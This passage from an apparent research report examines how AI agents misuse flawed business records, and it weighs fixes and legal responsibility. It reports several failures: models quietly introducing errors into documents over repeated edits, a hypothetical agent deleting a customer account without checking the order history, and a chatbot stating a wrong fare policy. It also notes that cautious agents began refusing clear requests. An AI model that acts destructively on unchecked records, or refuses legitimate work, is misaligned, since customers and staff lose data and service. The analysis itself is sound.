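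They repeated this ten times per document, for a total of 20 edits. The score depends only on content, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower it, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The table shows four of the 19 models. A large failure is a pair of edits that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by then |
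|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25 points on average. Most of the loss came from large failures, with many nearly perfect edits in between, so a manager who found the first few edits clean would learn little about the rest. Weaker models mostly deleted content, but the best ones mostly kept it and introduced errors. Such errors are harder to notice, because a missing ledger entry changes the number of entries, while an altered one may not.

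Models did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Leaving irrelevant files out of the input raised its usual score from 71.5 to 77.8. Python code was the only field where most models kept documents almost intact.

These figures probably overstate the damage in a well-run office today. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. An agent in an office can also change one cell of a spreadsheet without rewriting the rest. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, the models' scores fell slightly, but the set-up was basic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions against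 treating that set-up as representative of production systems, many of which add verification steps and human oversight. Still, errors that build up in a handbook may go unnoticed, because few offices compare it with the version from 20 edits ago.

### The next agent's evidence

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes an agent's memory as a loop. What the agent has stored shapes its decisions, and its decisions determine what it stores next, so one bad entry can mislead it for a long time. Repeated summaries also tend to drop rare details. Du's example is an instruction never to call a company's live database directly, which may survive the first summary but disappear by the third. Du infers this from how such systems work and does not measure it.

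A company's archive could form a similar loop, though more slowly and with more participants. Suppose an agent wrongly archives the garden centre's account in October, and the software logs the change under the sales manager's name. In February, another agent preparing the spring offers sees the manager's name on the change, infers that the company has finished with this customer, and leaves the garden centre off the list. The garden centre hears nothing and places its March order elsewhere. By April it has gone more than 12 months without ordering from the company, so even the handbook's rule now supports archiving the account.

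Experiments have measured the early steps of this sequence. Agents act on readings that the records leave open, and they damage documents. In cases from Yu et al., agents also built on a colleague's wrong record within one task. None of these studies tested whether a wrong record affects a different agent's later guess about what people want, so that part is an inference. It is plausible because agents in other tests relied on notes clearly labelled as retired, and an entry under a manager's name carries no such warning. But people can also stop the error from spreading, since the garden centre may phone to ask where its offer is.

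As a toy example, suppose staff have cleared out inactive accounts three times, twice using billing's definition and once using the sales team's. An agent then takes over. For each new clean-up, it copies the definition from a randomly chosen earlier one, and the new clean-up joins the archive it chooses from. If nobody interrupts, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the sales team's definition will account for most of the clean-ups in the long run. An agent that always followed the majority would avoid this, but it would keep using whichever definition happened to lead at the start.

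After 97 clean-ups by the agent, the archive holds 100 examples. The agent's 97 add no information about what the staff wanted, but an agent that counts all 100 will be far more confident than one that saw only the first three, unless each entry shows whether a person or an agent made the choice.

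## Definitions, contracts and reference stores as repairs

A company can repair its records by marking each clean-up as a person's choice or an agent's. It can also define its terms in writing, have software check its tables, add sources and dates to its documents, or collect its rules in one place for all its agents. Each of these repairs requires someone to do the work, and most tests of them so far are small.

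### Definitions that every agent shares

A semantic layer is a set of shared definitions that sits between a company's data and whoever queries it. It holds the meaning of each business term and usually the calculation. An agent that needs the customers whose contracts have ended can then use the query that billing approved instead of writing its own. Vendors sell a broader version as a "context layer". *57% of enterprises have watched AI agents be confidently wrong* (2026), a report by the news site VentureBeat, describes a context layer as a shared model of what business data means, which a company builds once so that each agent doesn't have to work it out.

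A semantic layer could stop an agent from mixing up the two lists of inactive customers if someone updates it when the sales team shortens its limit from 90 days to 60. The agent still can't learn from it which list a manager meant.

Writing the definitions can also take too much work. *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 18 software services in which "offer" has eligibility rules in ordering, validity rules in the catalogue and discount rules in billing. A single customer order can involve well over a thousand rules, many worded almost identically. The team decided against defining every term because that would have taken up most of the project and the rules changed with each release.

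It used provenance instead. AI agents had written the documents from the program code, and each document was already labelled with the service it described. When someone asks why the ordering service rejected an offer, a small model first identifies the service, and the search then covers only that service's documents. In one illustrative case, this leaves nine documents, so the catalogue's nearly identical rule can't appear in the results. If another check shows that the nine aren't enough, the search widens to the whole collection.

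The team built this in under a week, and it has helped developers analyse more than 100 faults in live software. But Agrawal and colleagues have not yet measured how often it finds the right rule, and they do not claim that it works on documents that people wrote, which make up most of an office archive. A database row comes from a known system, so an agent can at least tell billing's "inactive" from the sales team's, but someone would have to add that information to a handbook page.

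### Contracts that software can check

A data contract turns part of a definition into something a program can test. In *Not Your Usual Type(s)*, Montana, Marc and colleagues (2026) describe the version that their company, Bauplan, is building into its data platform. The person who creates a table lists each column's type, whether it may be empty, which values it may hold, what it means and which earlier column it came from.

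Software checks the contract at three points. It can catch some errors while a programmer is writing the code. Before a job starts, it compares each step's declared output with the next step's required input. While the job runs, it compares the actual data with the contract before saving anything.

For the company with the inactive accounts, a contract would catch some changes and miss others:

| Change | Would the checks catch it? |
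|---|---|
| "Last order" disappears, but a later step needs it | Yes |
| The dates turn into text | Yes |
| A required date is empty | Yes |
| "Inactive" goes from 90 days to 60 | No, because the type and the two values stay the same |
| The import script enters 1 September for everyone | No, because 1 September is a valid date |

A contract that requires a date could even cause the import error. One that permits "unknown" would leave the gap visible.

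Montana and colleagues address changes of meaning with an example from passenger data for the *Titanic*. Two tables each have a column for ticket class, but one covers only women in first and second class. An analyst who joins the tables and uses the wrong column can get believable figures that leave people out. A contract lets its author name the table a column came from, and an agent can read this before it writes a query. The agent can also read written descriptions, which Bauplan stores with the table. However, no program checks a description against the sales team's settings page, so a description that nobody updates would give the agent a clear but false account.

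A contract's list of permitted values may be more useful to an agent than its designers intended. A contract for the old contact form's data would have listed only "phone" and "post". The agent didn't know these were the only options when it concluded that customers had turned down email. Because Bauplan stores these notes with each version of a table, the list would still be available after the form was redesigned. The list could still mislead an agent if the table allowed a value that the form never offered.

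The paper draws on more than a year of running millions of jobs, but it describes a design and doesn't measure how many faults the contracts prevent.

### Labels and expiry dates

An expiry date on the staff handbook would have made someone recheck its 12-month deletion rule. The date limits how long the rule can go unconfirmed, but it can't show that the rule is wrong.

*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes software that manages such dates along with access rights. It is modeled on Kubernetes, a widely used system that keeps programs running as their operators specified. Each department writes a file that lists its sources, who may read them and how old the information may get, for example one hour for current sales deals. A program keeps comparing the file with the actual state of the sources.

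Mouzouni tested a proof-of-concept prototype on eight invented documents from a consulting firm with ten employees. The most useful result was a failure caused by one missing setting. Each document got its access label from the connector, the program that fetched it. Without the setting, the sales connector fetched every document and labeled it as readable by sales. An agent acting for a sales representative then received personnel or finance content in 38 of its 47 queries, and every permission check passed.

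The first versions of the paper, from April 2026, counted the system's leak rate as an improvement, which a November revision corrected. With the right labels nothing leaked, but that follows from the design. The system with those labels found a relevant result for 28 of the 35 queries that the agent was allowed to answer. A plain filter that removed forbidden documents and kept the top three results found one for 29.

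Labels such as "current" or "approved" could fail in the same way. If a script marks every handbook page as reviewed when an organization moves to new software, agents will trust the pages more, even though nobody has read them.

The expiry dates did little in the prototype. One query returned an older report that described a project as "on track" and a later one that described it as "at risk", with nothing to show which was current. The software checked only whether each source was up to date, and every source was. It also never attached the results of its checks to the documents it delivered, so an agent would have received an expired document marked as fresh.

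### A common store of rules

In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) at SAP Signavio, a maker of business process management software, suggest that a company keep its rules in one store that all its agents consult. Each rule has its own entry, which lists its source, the cases it applies to, the required action and the reason for it. Software extracts candidate rules from the company's documents and compares them with the existing entries, and an expert accepts, edits or rejects each change.

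If the company lowers the price difference it will accept on an invoice from 250 euros to 100, one edit to the store reaches every agent. In the campsite's case, the handbook's deletion rule and the request to keep seasonal customers would show up as a conflict when someone added the second one to the store. A person with the authority to decide could then resolve it once, before any agent had to act.

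The trial was again only a proof of concept. An agent had to enter employees' purchase requests correctly and refuse any that broke a rule. The researchers wrote ten requests and nine documents, five of which contained a total of 11 purchasing rules. They ran each request four times.

| What the agent could consult | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company rules | 30% correct | 30% correct |
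| Ordinary document search | 70% | 80% |
| The store of rules | 88% | 95% |

When an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre (the code for the department that pays), the search missed the finance policy requiring one for every purchase because the policy didn't mention notebooks. The reference store's entry for that rule applied to all purchase requests.

The advantage is plausible but uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is 38 correct runs out of 40 compared with 32, all from the same ten requests. The search returned only five passages of about 600 characters each. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also didn't test an agent that could read all nine documents, because a large company has far too many for that. But the comparison would have been easy to run with nine, and that agent might have done just as well. The trial also doesn't show how well the store works when sources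 conflict.

Most of the store's remaining errors were refusals of permitted purchases, because the software had extracted one rule too broadly. In a real company, every agent that used the store would make the same mistake. The reviewing expert is supposed to prevent this, but the paper does not specify how long the reviews would take.

### The survey of July 2026

One survey seems to suggest that these repairs backfire. In its July wave, covered in VentureBeat's *Enterprises with AI context layers report agent failures*, 68 percent of companies had traced a confident wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent business context, and 37 percent had done so more than once. A briefing with the same title from the consultancy Renascence (2026) gives the sample as 101 companies with more than 100 employees each and the period as the past six months. The companies reported on themselves,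 so the survey doesn't measure how often their agents were wrong.

The contrast was clearest in the June wave, which also had 101 companies. Among companies that were running or building a context layer, 78 percent reported such a failure, compared with 20 percent of those with no plans for one. The gap is probably too large to be chance. But 25 percent of all the companies were running a layer and 34 percent were still building one, so more than half of the first group had no finished layer, and an unfinished layer is unlikely to have caused many failures.

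The failures may have come first. Companies that have had failures are more likely to adopt a layer, according to thenote.app's summary of the June report. Companies that adopt one may also use agents more, as Renascence suggests, and so have more chances to see an agent fail. Company size could also play a part, since larger companies report more failures.

VentureBeat favours better detection as the explanation, and a hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose a company without a layer gets 100 wrong answers in six months and has a 1 percent chance of tracing each one. Its chance of tracing at least one is 63 percent. A second company has a layer that halves the wrong answers to 50 and raises the chance of tracing each one to 5 percent. Its chance of tracing at least one is 92 percent.

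The layers themselves may also be wrong. Renascence warns that a layer with unresolved conflicts can turn inconsistent inputs into confident answers, much as the overly broad purchasing rule produced confident refusals. The survey can't rule this out for companies whose layers are running, and it can't confirm that better detection is the reason. VentureBeat goes too far in treating a clean record as a warning sign, because a company with two agents and simple data may really have had no failures. A fairer test would be to ask a company's agents the same questions, with known answers, before and after it introduces a layer.

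The rise in reported failures from 57 percent in June to 68 percent in July is even weaker evidence. Each wave included about 100 companies, so the 11-point difference could be chance, and the six-month periods the two waves covered overlap by about five months. Answers to another question in VentureBeat's surveys changed even more in a month. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the proportion of companies that let agents make some changes to live systems with no person checking, or plan to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August.

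### Letting people see what the agent has inferred

If nobody recorded that the garden centre wants a pause until March, the agent can't learn this from a definition or contract. It could instead show the owner what it has inferred and let them correct it.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 18 regular ChatGPT users. The study's software extracted facts from each person's past messages, drew inferences from them, and linked every inference to the messages behind it. The participants rated 215 inferences. They had picked about half of these themselves, and the software picked the rest for their sensitivity.

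Participants considered 77 percent of the inferences accurate. Many of the mistakes would be familiar in an office. The software treated a detail from a job description that one person had pasted in as a fact about that person, and it treated another person's one-time request as a habit. It also drew some inferences from messages that somebody else had written on a shared account. In each case the software misjudged why the text was there, and the person concerned could see this at once. Links to the original messages helped people decide what to do about an inference.

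Participants didn't always want a correction. Of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, they didn't think 23 were worth the system having. Some people wanted an inference to expire with the task it came from, and others wanted to keep it but restrict who could use it. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average comfort was 3.75 if the AI platform used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act for them. Fourteen of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

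The study used personal chats and didn't ask about employers, and its participants were mostly young and familiar with AI. At work, it matters a great deal who sees the list. In an example from Monteiro and colleagues, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave from her manager. From this, the model can infer something about her health and how she gets on with the manager. Alice can correct the inference if a workplace agent shows it to her, but showing it to her manager would expose her private life. Patterns across a group can also be sensitive. Mouzouni gives the example of a department in which everyone is searching for policies on layoffs. Each search is permitted, but together they reveal something that no single search does.

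Customers are an easier case. Before archiving the garden centre's account, the company could write to say it believes the garden centre has stopped ordering and ask whether that is right. The reply form should have room for free text, because a customer choosing between "yes" and "no" couldn't answer "not until March", just as the old contact form left out email. The company could infer little from silence, since many customers won't read the message. The study's participants each had half an hour set aside to rate about 12 inferences, far more attention than a supplier can expect from its customers.

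### Cleaner records or more careful agents

A company can improve its records or have its agents check and ask questions more often. The two approaches fix different faults and require work from different people.

| Repair | What it can fix | What it leaves | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | One word with several meanings | Which meaning a person intended | The departments that use the word |
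| Data contracts | Missing or malformed values | False values that look valid | The engineers who produce the data |
| Sources and expiry dates | Old rules that nobody has confirmed | Conflicts between current records | The authors of the documents |
| A store of rules | Written rules that a search misses | Rules that nobody wrote down | The experts who approve entries |
| Visible inferences | Wrong guesses about a person | Guesses that nobody checks | The customers and staff concerned |
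| More careful agents | Doubts that the records raise | Faults that leave no trace | Whoever answers the questions |

The people who clean up records often gain little from it. A billing clerk who labels each email address with its owner's name helps the marketing team's agent but doesn't make any invoice more accurate. Unless the company pays for that time or makes it part of somebody's job, the labels will probably fall out of date within a few months. Careful agents don't need the records cleaned up, but each question they ask takes some of the manager's time.

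For a single word, the time spent agreeing on a definition is easy to compare with the time spent answering agents' questions. Suppose that three people need an hour each to agree on the meanings of "inactive", and that each question from an agent takes a manager two minutes. The meeting then takes as much time as answering 90 questions. Agents that ask ten times a week will reach that number in nine weeks, but if they ask only twice a year, it will take 45 years, and the company should let them ask. The meeting is worth more if it also prevents wrong deletions, and less if the definition needs regular updates.

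A log of the agents' questions would therefore be a good guide to which definitions to write first. But it wouldn't reveal the false order dates of 1 September, because an agent that saw nothing odd about them wouldn't have asked.

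## Who is responsible when the records mislead the agent

When an agent acts on a false record, the cost of the mistake may fall on a customer who has never seen the record.

Suppose the company adds a "seasonal" field to its sales software in June, so that keeping seasonal customers no longer depends on a chat message. An administrator sets the field to "no" for all 1,000 customers and asks the sales team to correct it where necessary. A clerk overlooks the garden centre. In October, the manager tells the agent to delete the inactive accounts but keep the seasonal ones. The garden centre hasn't ordered for more than 90 days and isn't marked as seasonal. The agent could open the order history, which shows one large order every March, but it doesn't check the history or ask anyone. It deletes the account, along with the agreed prices and delivery instructions. In March nobody can find the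 garden centre's details, so its order arrives two weeks late and it loses 10,000 euros in spring sales.

### Two faults and one loss

The account would have survived if either fault had been absent, assuming that the manager would have answered a question correctly:

| | The agent checks or asks | The agent does neither |
|---|---|---|
| The field is right | Account kept | Account kept |
| The field is wrong | Account kept | Account deleted |

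Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson objected to the common responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, and argued for judging each person's part.

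In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds people morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The usual test for a cause is that the outcome would not have happened without it. Both the clerk's oversight and the agent's failure to check meet this test, so neither the sales team nor the agent's developer can point to the other as the sole cause.

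But the test can't divide the loss between the two faults. The garden centre would have lost nothing if the field had been right or if the missing check had been made, so the test attributes the full 10,000 euros to each fault. That adds up to 20,000 euros, twice the actual loss. Deciding how much each party should pay requires other grounds, such as who neglected a duty. In Thompson's example, an oil company executive's failures contributed less to a spill than the actions of the workers on the rig, but they may still rank among the most important causes if the executive neglected a duty.

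The test also fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the error. Suppose a faulty script resets every "seasonal" field to "no" on the night before the clean-up. The clerk can argue that correcting the entry would have changed nothing, and the script's author can argue that the entry was already wrong. If both excuses count, nobody caused the error. Thompson therefore uses a modified test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act is a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no other sufficient act. Under this test, the clerk's oversight and the script are both causes.

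### Six parties

Applying Thompson's conditions means asking whether each party contributed to the harm, could have known about it, and could have prevented it.

| Party | Contributed? | Could have known? | Could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who writes the record | Yes, by missing the entry | Yes, from the order history | Yes, given enough time |
| Administrator who maintains the field | Yes, by starting everyone at "no" | Yes, because some customers are seasonal | Yes, by starting with "unknown", if the software allows it |
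| Manager who gives the instruction | Yes | Partly, since the sales team was still correcting the field | Yes, by asking for a list first |
| Deployer, here the company | Yes, by allowing deletions without approval | Yes, because wrong entries are common | Yes, by requiring approval or keeping a backup |
| Vendor of the sales software | Perhaps, if it offers no "unknown" and no undo | Not about this customer | Partly, by offering both |
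| Developer of the model | Yes, if training left the agent inclined to act without looking | Yes about the habit, no about the field | Partly, through training and testing |

Thompson writes that an executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By that standard, someone at the company could be responsible without having foreseen trouble with the garden centre. A field that starts at "no" for 1,000 customers is wrong for every seasonal customer until someone corrects it. Whoever let the agent delete accounts in October could have asked how many of those records had been corrected.

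The clerk may have a better excuse. If the sales director allowed one afternoon for checking 1,000 accounts, some errors were unavoidable, and much of the blame moves to the director. The administrator couldn't have entered "unknown" if the software accepted only "yes" or "no". Thompson doesn't think such limits remove all responsibility, but he insists on asking which alternatives people realistically had. The choice set therefore matters when judging people's conduct, as it does when inferring what they want.

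The table leaves out the agent, even though the agent deleted the account. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that co-author Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: responsibility spread across many hands, treating software errors as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet for a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal part but has no intentions. The comparison works for practical purposes here, because the agent can't compensate the garden centre and blaming it would distract from the people who can. Some philosophers would still question the comparison for an agent that plans its own steps.

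As Cooper and colleagues point out, an error that everyone accepted as inevitable can become negligence once better tools exist. This may already be happening with agents. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, most earlier agents acted even when a second match had been counted, while the newest models never did. A developer whose agent still does this in 2027 will find it hard to call the error unavoidable.

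Software had the problem of many hands long before AI agents. Nissenbaum attributed it to the companies that write the software, the separate teams within each company, the other programs the software depends on, and the hardware. Cooper and colleagues add the suppliers of trained models, who build for general use and may not foresee a customer's purpose. An office archive adds people who never meant to contribute to an AI system, such as the colleague who once asked in chat to keep seasonal customers.

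It also matters whom the responsible people must answer to. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain itself to another that can question it, judge it and perhaps penalise it. The garden centre suffered the loss, so it has a strong claim to an explanation. But it knows only that nobody could find its account, and it won't know what to ask unless the company tells it that an agent deleted the account.

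### Why the field stays wrong

Correcting the "seasonal" field is tedious, and nobody in the sales team earns a bonus for it. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, found the same lack of reward among people who build AI for uses such as healthcare, farming and credit. They interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries in 2020. They use "data cascade" to mean a chain of harmful effects that starts with a data problem and grows as a project goes on. Ninety-two percent of the practitioners had experienced at least one, and 45 percent two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two to three years to show.

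The practitioners described data work as slow and hard to track, while building new models led to publications and jobs. The people who collected the data often gained even less. One community health worker in India had stopped collecting it carefully because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month either way. In another project, staff forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded a position every hour when the model needed one every five minutes.

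Paying people more doesn't always improve the data. In a few projects, high payments led people to collect too much of the same kind of data, and some field workers invented data when they were unpaid or paid by the task. In one healthcare project, showing collectors the quality of their data as they entered it made them more careful. The sales software could similarly show a customer's order dates beside the "seasonal" field.

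Sambasivan and colleagues also describe how much a small piece of documentation can matter. A medical robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed the schema without understanding the context. A team studying marine life saved a large part of a rare data set because somebody had noted the time of a lunch break, which later explained a fault in the data.

In another case, a developer who built credit models from insurers' past decisions estimated that 10 to 15 percent of those decisions were wrong, and nobody could correct them. A workplace agent is in a similar position when it uses old clean-ups to learn what a company wants.

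The 92 percent figure comes from the accounts of people recruited partly through professional networks and personal contacts. Most of the projects also collected data to train a model, whereas an office archive exists for other purposes, so the figure does not measure how often office records fail. The incentives are probably worse in an office, since a clerk who updates a field may not know that an agent will ever read it. If so, a fair judgement of the clerk has to take into account the managers who decided how the clerk should spend their time.

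### The airline's chatbot

Courts have decided few cases about AI systems that contradict a company's own records. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, and linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction within days, but Air Canada refused it.

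Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave wrong information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. The tribunal accepted all of this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

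The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. But it couldn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. It had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal couldn't know whether the chatbot had used an outdated document, misread a current one or invented the rule. It didn't need to know, because the customer's claim didn't depend on whether the records or the chatbot was at fault.

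The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never put in evidence, so a better-prepared company might do better. The garden centre's case differs because nobody gave it false information, so it would probably rely on its supply contract. In many legal systems a supplier that delivers late has broken the contract even if it took reasonable care, so the company would have to pay without any inquiry into the clerk or the agent.

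### Assistants and electronic agents

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has a rule for ambiguous instructions. Zhao and colleagues quote it from the American Law Institute's 1958 restatement of agency law, a summary that American courts often follow. An assistant who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act on one of them. An assistant with no reason to notice the ambiguity may act on a reasonable interpretation, even if the employer meant something else.

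Under that rule, a human assistant who had seen only the sales software could reasonably treat 90 days without an order as "inactive", but one who had also seen billing's definition should ask. The look-or-ask standard for AI agents makes a similar distinction, though it is stricter about claims nobody has checked.

The institute's 2006 restatement, however, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. A company can sometimes escape a deal because the human employee who made it had no authority to do so and the other side should have known. That argument is much harder to make when the company's own instrument made the deal.

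The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. That definition is broad enough to include today's AI agents. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. If a company's agent misreads an old order and buys 500 boxes from a supplier when the company needed 50, the lack of human review won't by itself release the company from the contract.

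Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes, but only if they are individuals who made the error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. Suppose the garden centre's owner types 500 boxes instead of 50 into the company's ordering system, which gives no chance to correct the number. The owner can cancel the effect of the mistake if they report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and haven't benefited from them. A contract can't remove this right.

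The company couldn't use that rule for its own agent's 500 boxes, so it would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps mainly when the other side had reason to notice the error. And the Act doesn't cover deleting the garden centre's account, because changing an internal record is not a transaction between two parties.

### European duties on data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law that deals most directly with a wrong field. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organizations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. Whether data are accurate enough therefore depends on how they are used, as in Wang and Strong's idea of data quality. An incorrect "no" that was harmless while nobody used the field may become a breach once an agent deletes accounts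 because of it.

The duty falls on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. Here, that is the deployer. Article 16 also gives people a right to have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. The garden centre's owner could use this to add "not until March" to a record that otherwise allows only "active" or "inactive". Article 82 lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, and the controller is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

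But the regulation protects living people, not companies. If the garden centre is one person's business, its account probably counts as that person's data. If it is a limited company, the order history and the "seasonal" field are mostly outside the regulation, although a named employee's email address is still covered.

The EU AI Act has two articles about data, and neither applies yet. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include employment, education and law enforcement, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, while the date for AI in the safety components of regulated products is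 2 August 2028.

The high-risk list does not cover an agent that tidies a customer list, but it could cover the same agent reading the same archive if the company used it to rank job applicants or to assign work based on employees' behavior.

The two articles cover different data and different parties:

| | Article 10 | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | The deployer |
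| Which data | Data for training, validating and testing the system | Input data that the deployer controls |
| What the data must be | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Relevant and sufficiently representative |

Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This is close to requiring an explicit record model, but it applies only to the data used to build the system. The emails and database fields that an agent reads at work are input data under Article 26, which doesn't mention errors. A company could therefore give a recruitment agent personnel records that are relevant and representative but partly wrong without clearly breaking Article 26's rule on input data, although the GDPR's accuracy duty would still apply.

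Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them. Deployers must keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If the campsite's account disappears in mid-October and the campsite notices in March, a log kept for six months will still show what happened, but the log may be gone by late April, when the campsite usually orders.

### Defective software and vendor contracts

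The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive doesn't count information as a product, so a wrong "seasonal" field can't be a defective product, though software that deletes accounts because of that field might be.

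The directive won't help the garden centre, because only natural persons can claim, and it doesn't cover damage to data that people use for professional purposes. It could help a family whose photographs disappear because an agent at a photo-storage company mistook their account for an abandoned one. The family would still have to show that the software was defective, and what people may expect from an agent working from false records is an open question. If a court orders the software's maker to disclose relevant evidence and the maker fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

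Under the directive, the maker's liability to the injured person also isn't reduced when a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause the damage. In the photographs case, the software's maker would have to pay the family in full, even though the storage company had kept a wrong record, and then try to recover some of the money from the storage company. The family wouldn't have to work out which fault mattered more.

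Contracts between businesses often settle the question in the vendor's favour. Salesforce's standard services agreement, for example, has long made the customer responsible for the accuracy of its data. Such a clause is reasonable for a database, since the vendor can't know whether the garden centre is seasonal. It is less reasonable when the vendor also supplies an agent that could have opened the order history. The clause makes the customer responsible for the incorrect field but doesn't address whether the agent should have checked it.

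Many contracts also cap the vendor's liability at the fees for the past year. If the company pays 6,000 euros a year and owes the garden centre 10,000, the company must cover at least 4,000 itself, even if the agent was entirely at fault. Nissenbaum described such terms in 1996 in her fourth barrier, ownership without liability. The terms bind only those who agreed to them, so the company can't use its contract with the vendor to refuse the garden centre's claim. The directive likewise prevents makers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people.

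### Deployer, developer or nobody

There is a strong case for placing the duty on the deployer, which chose to use the agent, benefits from it, decides what it may delete, and is the only party that can ask both sales and billing what "inactive" means. Customers also know who the deployer is but may never learn which model it used. *Moffatt* and the GDPR both take this approach.

The weakness of this view is that a deployer has limited control over how its agent behaves. When Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to be cautious, many agents also stopped carrying out clear requests. The deployer may not control the agent's tools either. The payments company Stripe has a programming interface that reports when a customer search has more matches than it returned, but Stripe's tool for AI agents omits this signal. The Model Context Protocol has no field for marking a tool's result as partial.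 Zhao and colleagues suggest adding one, which no single deployer could do.

One argument for holding developers responsible is that a change to an agent reaches every company that uses it. If 2,000 companies use the same agent and each has five accounts like the garden centre's, training the agent to check order histories could save 10,000 accounts, whereas one company's clean-up saves five. Developers can also make agents more careful when a tool signals that another record exists, as the newest models show.

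But no developer can train an agent to notice a fault that leaves no trace. It therefore seems fair to ask whether the agent could have found a reason for doubt in what it could read. The garden centre's order history contained one, so the agent's developer shares the blame with the company that let the agent delete accounts unsupervised. If the history had stayed in the old software, as it did when the import script filled in false order dates, the agent would have had much less evidence of a problem. Most of the blame would then belong to the people who moved the data and those who allowed permanent deletions soon afterwards. If a tool hid the history, its vendor would deserve a share.

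A third view is that sometimes nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees define a responsibility void as a case in which several people's actions together produce an outcome that none of them is responsible for. They distinguish this from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The garden centre's case looks fragmented, because the clerk is responsible for the wrong entry, the administrator for the default, and the company for making the deletion permanent.

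Nobody might be responsible if the facts were different. Suppose the garden centre has only just become seasonal, and nothing, including its order history, shows this yet. The clerk checked every account carefully, the agent read everything available, the manager reviewed the list, and the company kept a backup that failed for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Everyone acted reasonably, but the account was still lost. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. That seems right for offices, where you can usually find somebody who skipped a check or set an impossible deadline.

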